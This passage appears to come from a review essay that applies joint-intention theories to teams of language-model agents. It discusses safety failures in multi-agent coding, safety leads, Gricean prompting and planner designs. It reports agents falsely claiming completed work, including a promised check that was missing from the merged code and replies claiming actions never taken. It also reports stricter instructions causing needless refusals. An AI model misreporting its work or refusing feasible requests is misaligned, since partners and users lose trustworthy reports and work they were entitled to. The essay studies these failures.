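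In the team version, a manager divided the work among eight programmers, who couldn't message each other. All nine agents ran on the same model. More capable models don't reliably work better together. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap (3 points) and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

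No programmer's part included checking what the finished program did to patients. Teams tested the complete program less often than single agents did, noticed harmful results less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they noticed. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. The analysis can't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, and the model that labelled them had access to each program's results.

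SharedPlans predicts trouble here, because a programmer who cares only about one module is more like Tony, the noodle contractor, than like a partner committed to the whole job. The theory is less helpful about the remedy. Srinivasan and colleagues told every programmer that they were personally responsible for the safety of the complete program, which should have helped if the missing element was commitment to the whole, but it didn't reliably close the gap. Grosz and Kraus had worried that several committed partners might duplicate a task, such as collecting the same child from child care, but in these teams the more serious risk was that nobody would do the task at all.

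What worked best was for the manager to name one programmer as safety lead, with the authority to change any file, and to publish a document specifying what safety required. Averaged over the models, these measures raised the share of sepsis cases caught as follows:

| Change to the team | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Written safety specification | 15 |
| Named safety lead | 26 |
| Both | 32 |
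| One agent instead of a team | 24 |

Naming a lead replaces a general intention that somebody look after safety with one agent's intention to do it. This is how Grosz and Kraus say a group should handle any unassigned step, such as making the coffee. Their definitions don't include checking the result as a step, so a designer has to add it to the recipe. The written specification seems to have worked differently. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the programmers more cautious about their own modules, and it didn't lead teams to test the program more often.

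Another version of the team required programmers to pass any safety concern to the manager, which resembles the duty to report in Cohen and Levesque's theory. This requirement didn't close the gap either, probably because the duty begins only when an agent discovers a problem, and agents that never run the complete program have little chance of discovering one.

None of these experiments shows whether an agent is committed to a partner's success. In CooperBench, for example, each agent was assigned to get its own feature into the merged program. An agent that left room for its partner's code might have done so only because a clash would have made both fail. An experimenter could guarantee the partner's feature, much like guaranteeing Kate a second pan, and see whether the agent still left room.

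### Promises and reports

Broken promises were the main cause of 32% of the failures that Khatua and colleagues reviewed. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so. Its partner relied on this, but the check was missing from the merged program.

A chatbot may promise something it can't do, such as reminding you about something tomorrow when it won't run again until you write to it. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how often models do this, using 293 requests such as reminders, callbacks and remembering a shellfish allergy for next time. They counted a reply as a failure if it made a promise the agent couldn't keep, made one it could keep without calling the necessary tool, or claimed to have done something it hadn't. When the agents had no tools and no information about when they would run, four small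 open models failed in 45.9% of replies. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in 4.4%, mostly because it declined or asked a question. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged the replies, including its own.

To have a full plan, an agent must believe it can do its part. An agent that promises something it cannot do still meets this condition if it wrongly believes it can, so a checker also has to compare the promise with what the agent's tools allow. This comparison is much easier than finding out what the agent believes.

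Intention also depends on tools, because an intention to do something tomorrow has to last until tomorrow. If an agent stops running between messages, something outside the model has to store the intention, such as an entry in a scheduler. Every model Tang and colleagues tested, including GPT-6.1 Sol, sometimes promised an action it had the tools for without making the call that would have arranged it. Those promises looked like intentions, but nothing would make the agent act on them. The test was lenient because it checked only that the agent had called a suitable tool, so a reminder set for the wrong day would have passed.

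Tang and colleagues tried three remedies. Telling the models when they run and what they remember nearly halved the small models' failures when they had no useful tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Stricter instructions removed most failures, but led the models to refuse many requests they could have carried out. Checking each reply and rewriting the bad ones removed still more failures, with fewer needless refusals.

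The theory of joint persistent goals doesn't address false reports of success. If Dan wrongly believes that dinner is ready and tells Kate so, he meets his duty to report but misleads her. In GRATE* and STEAM, programmers wrote the rules that decided when an agent had finished. A language model usually makes that judgement itself, so its partner needs evidence it can check, such as the changed code or the result of a test.

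### Adding explicit structure

Designers can also supply some of the theory's structure from outside the model, most simply by writing it into the prompt. In *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) did this with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, under which speakers should be sufficiently informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Their agent, based on GPT-4, helped a person collect gems from a grid with locked doors. If an instruction broke a maxim, the agent had to work out what the person meant or ask.

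In one case, the person asked, "Can you pass me the red keys?" There were three red keys, and two red doors blocked the way to a gem. With the maxims in its prompt, the agent concluded that the person needed two keys and passed the two nearest. Without the maxims, the same model passed one. If someone asked for a green key and there was none, the agent was supposed to say so and offer the keys that existed, which is the kind of answer Pollack wanted for people whose plans rest on a mistake.

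Across 55 instructions, the version with the maxims chose 95% of the correct actions, against 75% for the version without them, and its replies were a little over half as long. Both versions had instructions about common ground and the other person's beliefs, so the maxims themselves appear to have helped. But the first author scored all the replies, and the test covered single instructions, not the longer exchanges in which people and models would have to build an understanding. The agent's good answers show that it interpreted the requests well, which it could do without sharing the person's goal.

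Another approach is to store the plan outside the agents. *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (2026) proposes keeping intentions as shared records that a system can register, monitor and retire across agents while they work. This would revive the joint-intention records of GRATE*, except that the agents reading them could now be language models. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) points out that writing down a goal doesn't ensure that everyone interprets it compatibly or that it stays up to date. For example, the safety specification in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment helped inconsistently on its own.

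A designer can also have a conventional program do the reasoning, but the model may ignore it. Wang and colleagues gave their agents a solver that calculated the best plan from the agents' own estimates of the situation. The solver raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score on dividing up jobs from 53 to 81, but GPT-5.1 scored 76 with it and 80 without it. Following the solver's last suggestion would have earned GPT-5.1 an average of 97, but its final decision never matched that suggestion exactly. Agents often did the calculation themselves instead of using the solver.

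Groholski, Gu and Gopalan (2026), in *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue*, avoid this problem by letting a separate planner choose the actions. Their agents cook together in a simulated kitchen where new orders keep arriving. Each agent keeps a probability for every possible division of the work, and uses the language model only to judge what a remark says about that division. In the version where the agents can see everything:

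P(*ta* | *H*) ∝ P(*ta*) × ∏ P(**a**ₜ | *s*ₜ, *ta*) P(**z**ₜ | *ta*)

Here *ta* is a division of the work and *H* is everything the agent has seen and heard. At each moment *t*, *s* is the state of the kitchen, **a** is what the agents did and **z** is what they said. The product covers all the moments so far. A division becomes more probable if it makes the agents' actions and words less surprising.

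Suppose, with invented numbers, that Dan's agent thinks Kate's is equally likely to be making the salad or the burger. Kate's agent says, "I've got the burger." The language model gives this sentence a probability of 0.09 if her agent is making the burger and 0.01 if it is making the salad. Dan's agent is now 90% sure that it is the burger, and can start on the salad. The agents also use these probabilities to decide when to speak, sending a message when their uncertainty is at least 70% of the maximum. Kate's agent's remark lowers the uncertainty of Dan's agent from the maximum to about 47% of it, so Dan's agent does not send a message.

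Groholski and colleagues compared this design with a language-model agent that chose its own actions. That agent didn't complete any of the test configurations. This comparison shows the value of the whole planner, including its built-in knowledge of the recipes, so they also ran the planner without communication to measure what talking added. When the agents could see the whole kitchen, talking made little difference, because they could tell what their partners were doing by watching. When each saw only its own side and a shared counter, the silent version took about 58% longer on average. The experiment was small, with two kitchen layouts, at most three orders, and six runs of each configuration.

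Talking helped these cooks but hurt the household robots, though both had a limited view of their surroundings. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but one plausible reason is that the cooks' messages only changed the odds of different divisions of labour, which the planner also checked against its own observations. A household robot's message went straight into its partner's prompt, including any objects the sender had made up.

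The planner's probabilities determine both what the agent does and when it speaks, so they come closer to a belief that a checker could read than anything a language model writes about itself. They cover only part of the checklist, because the cooks can tell each other who is making what but can't ask a question, turn down a job or propose a different recipe.
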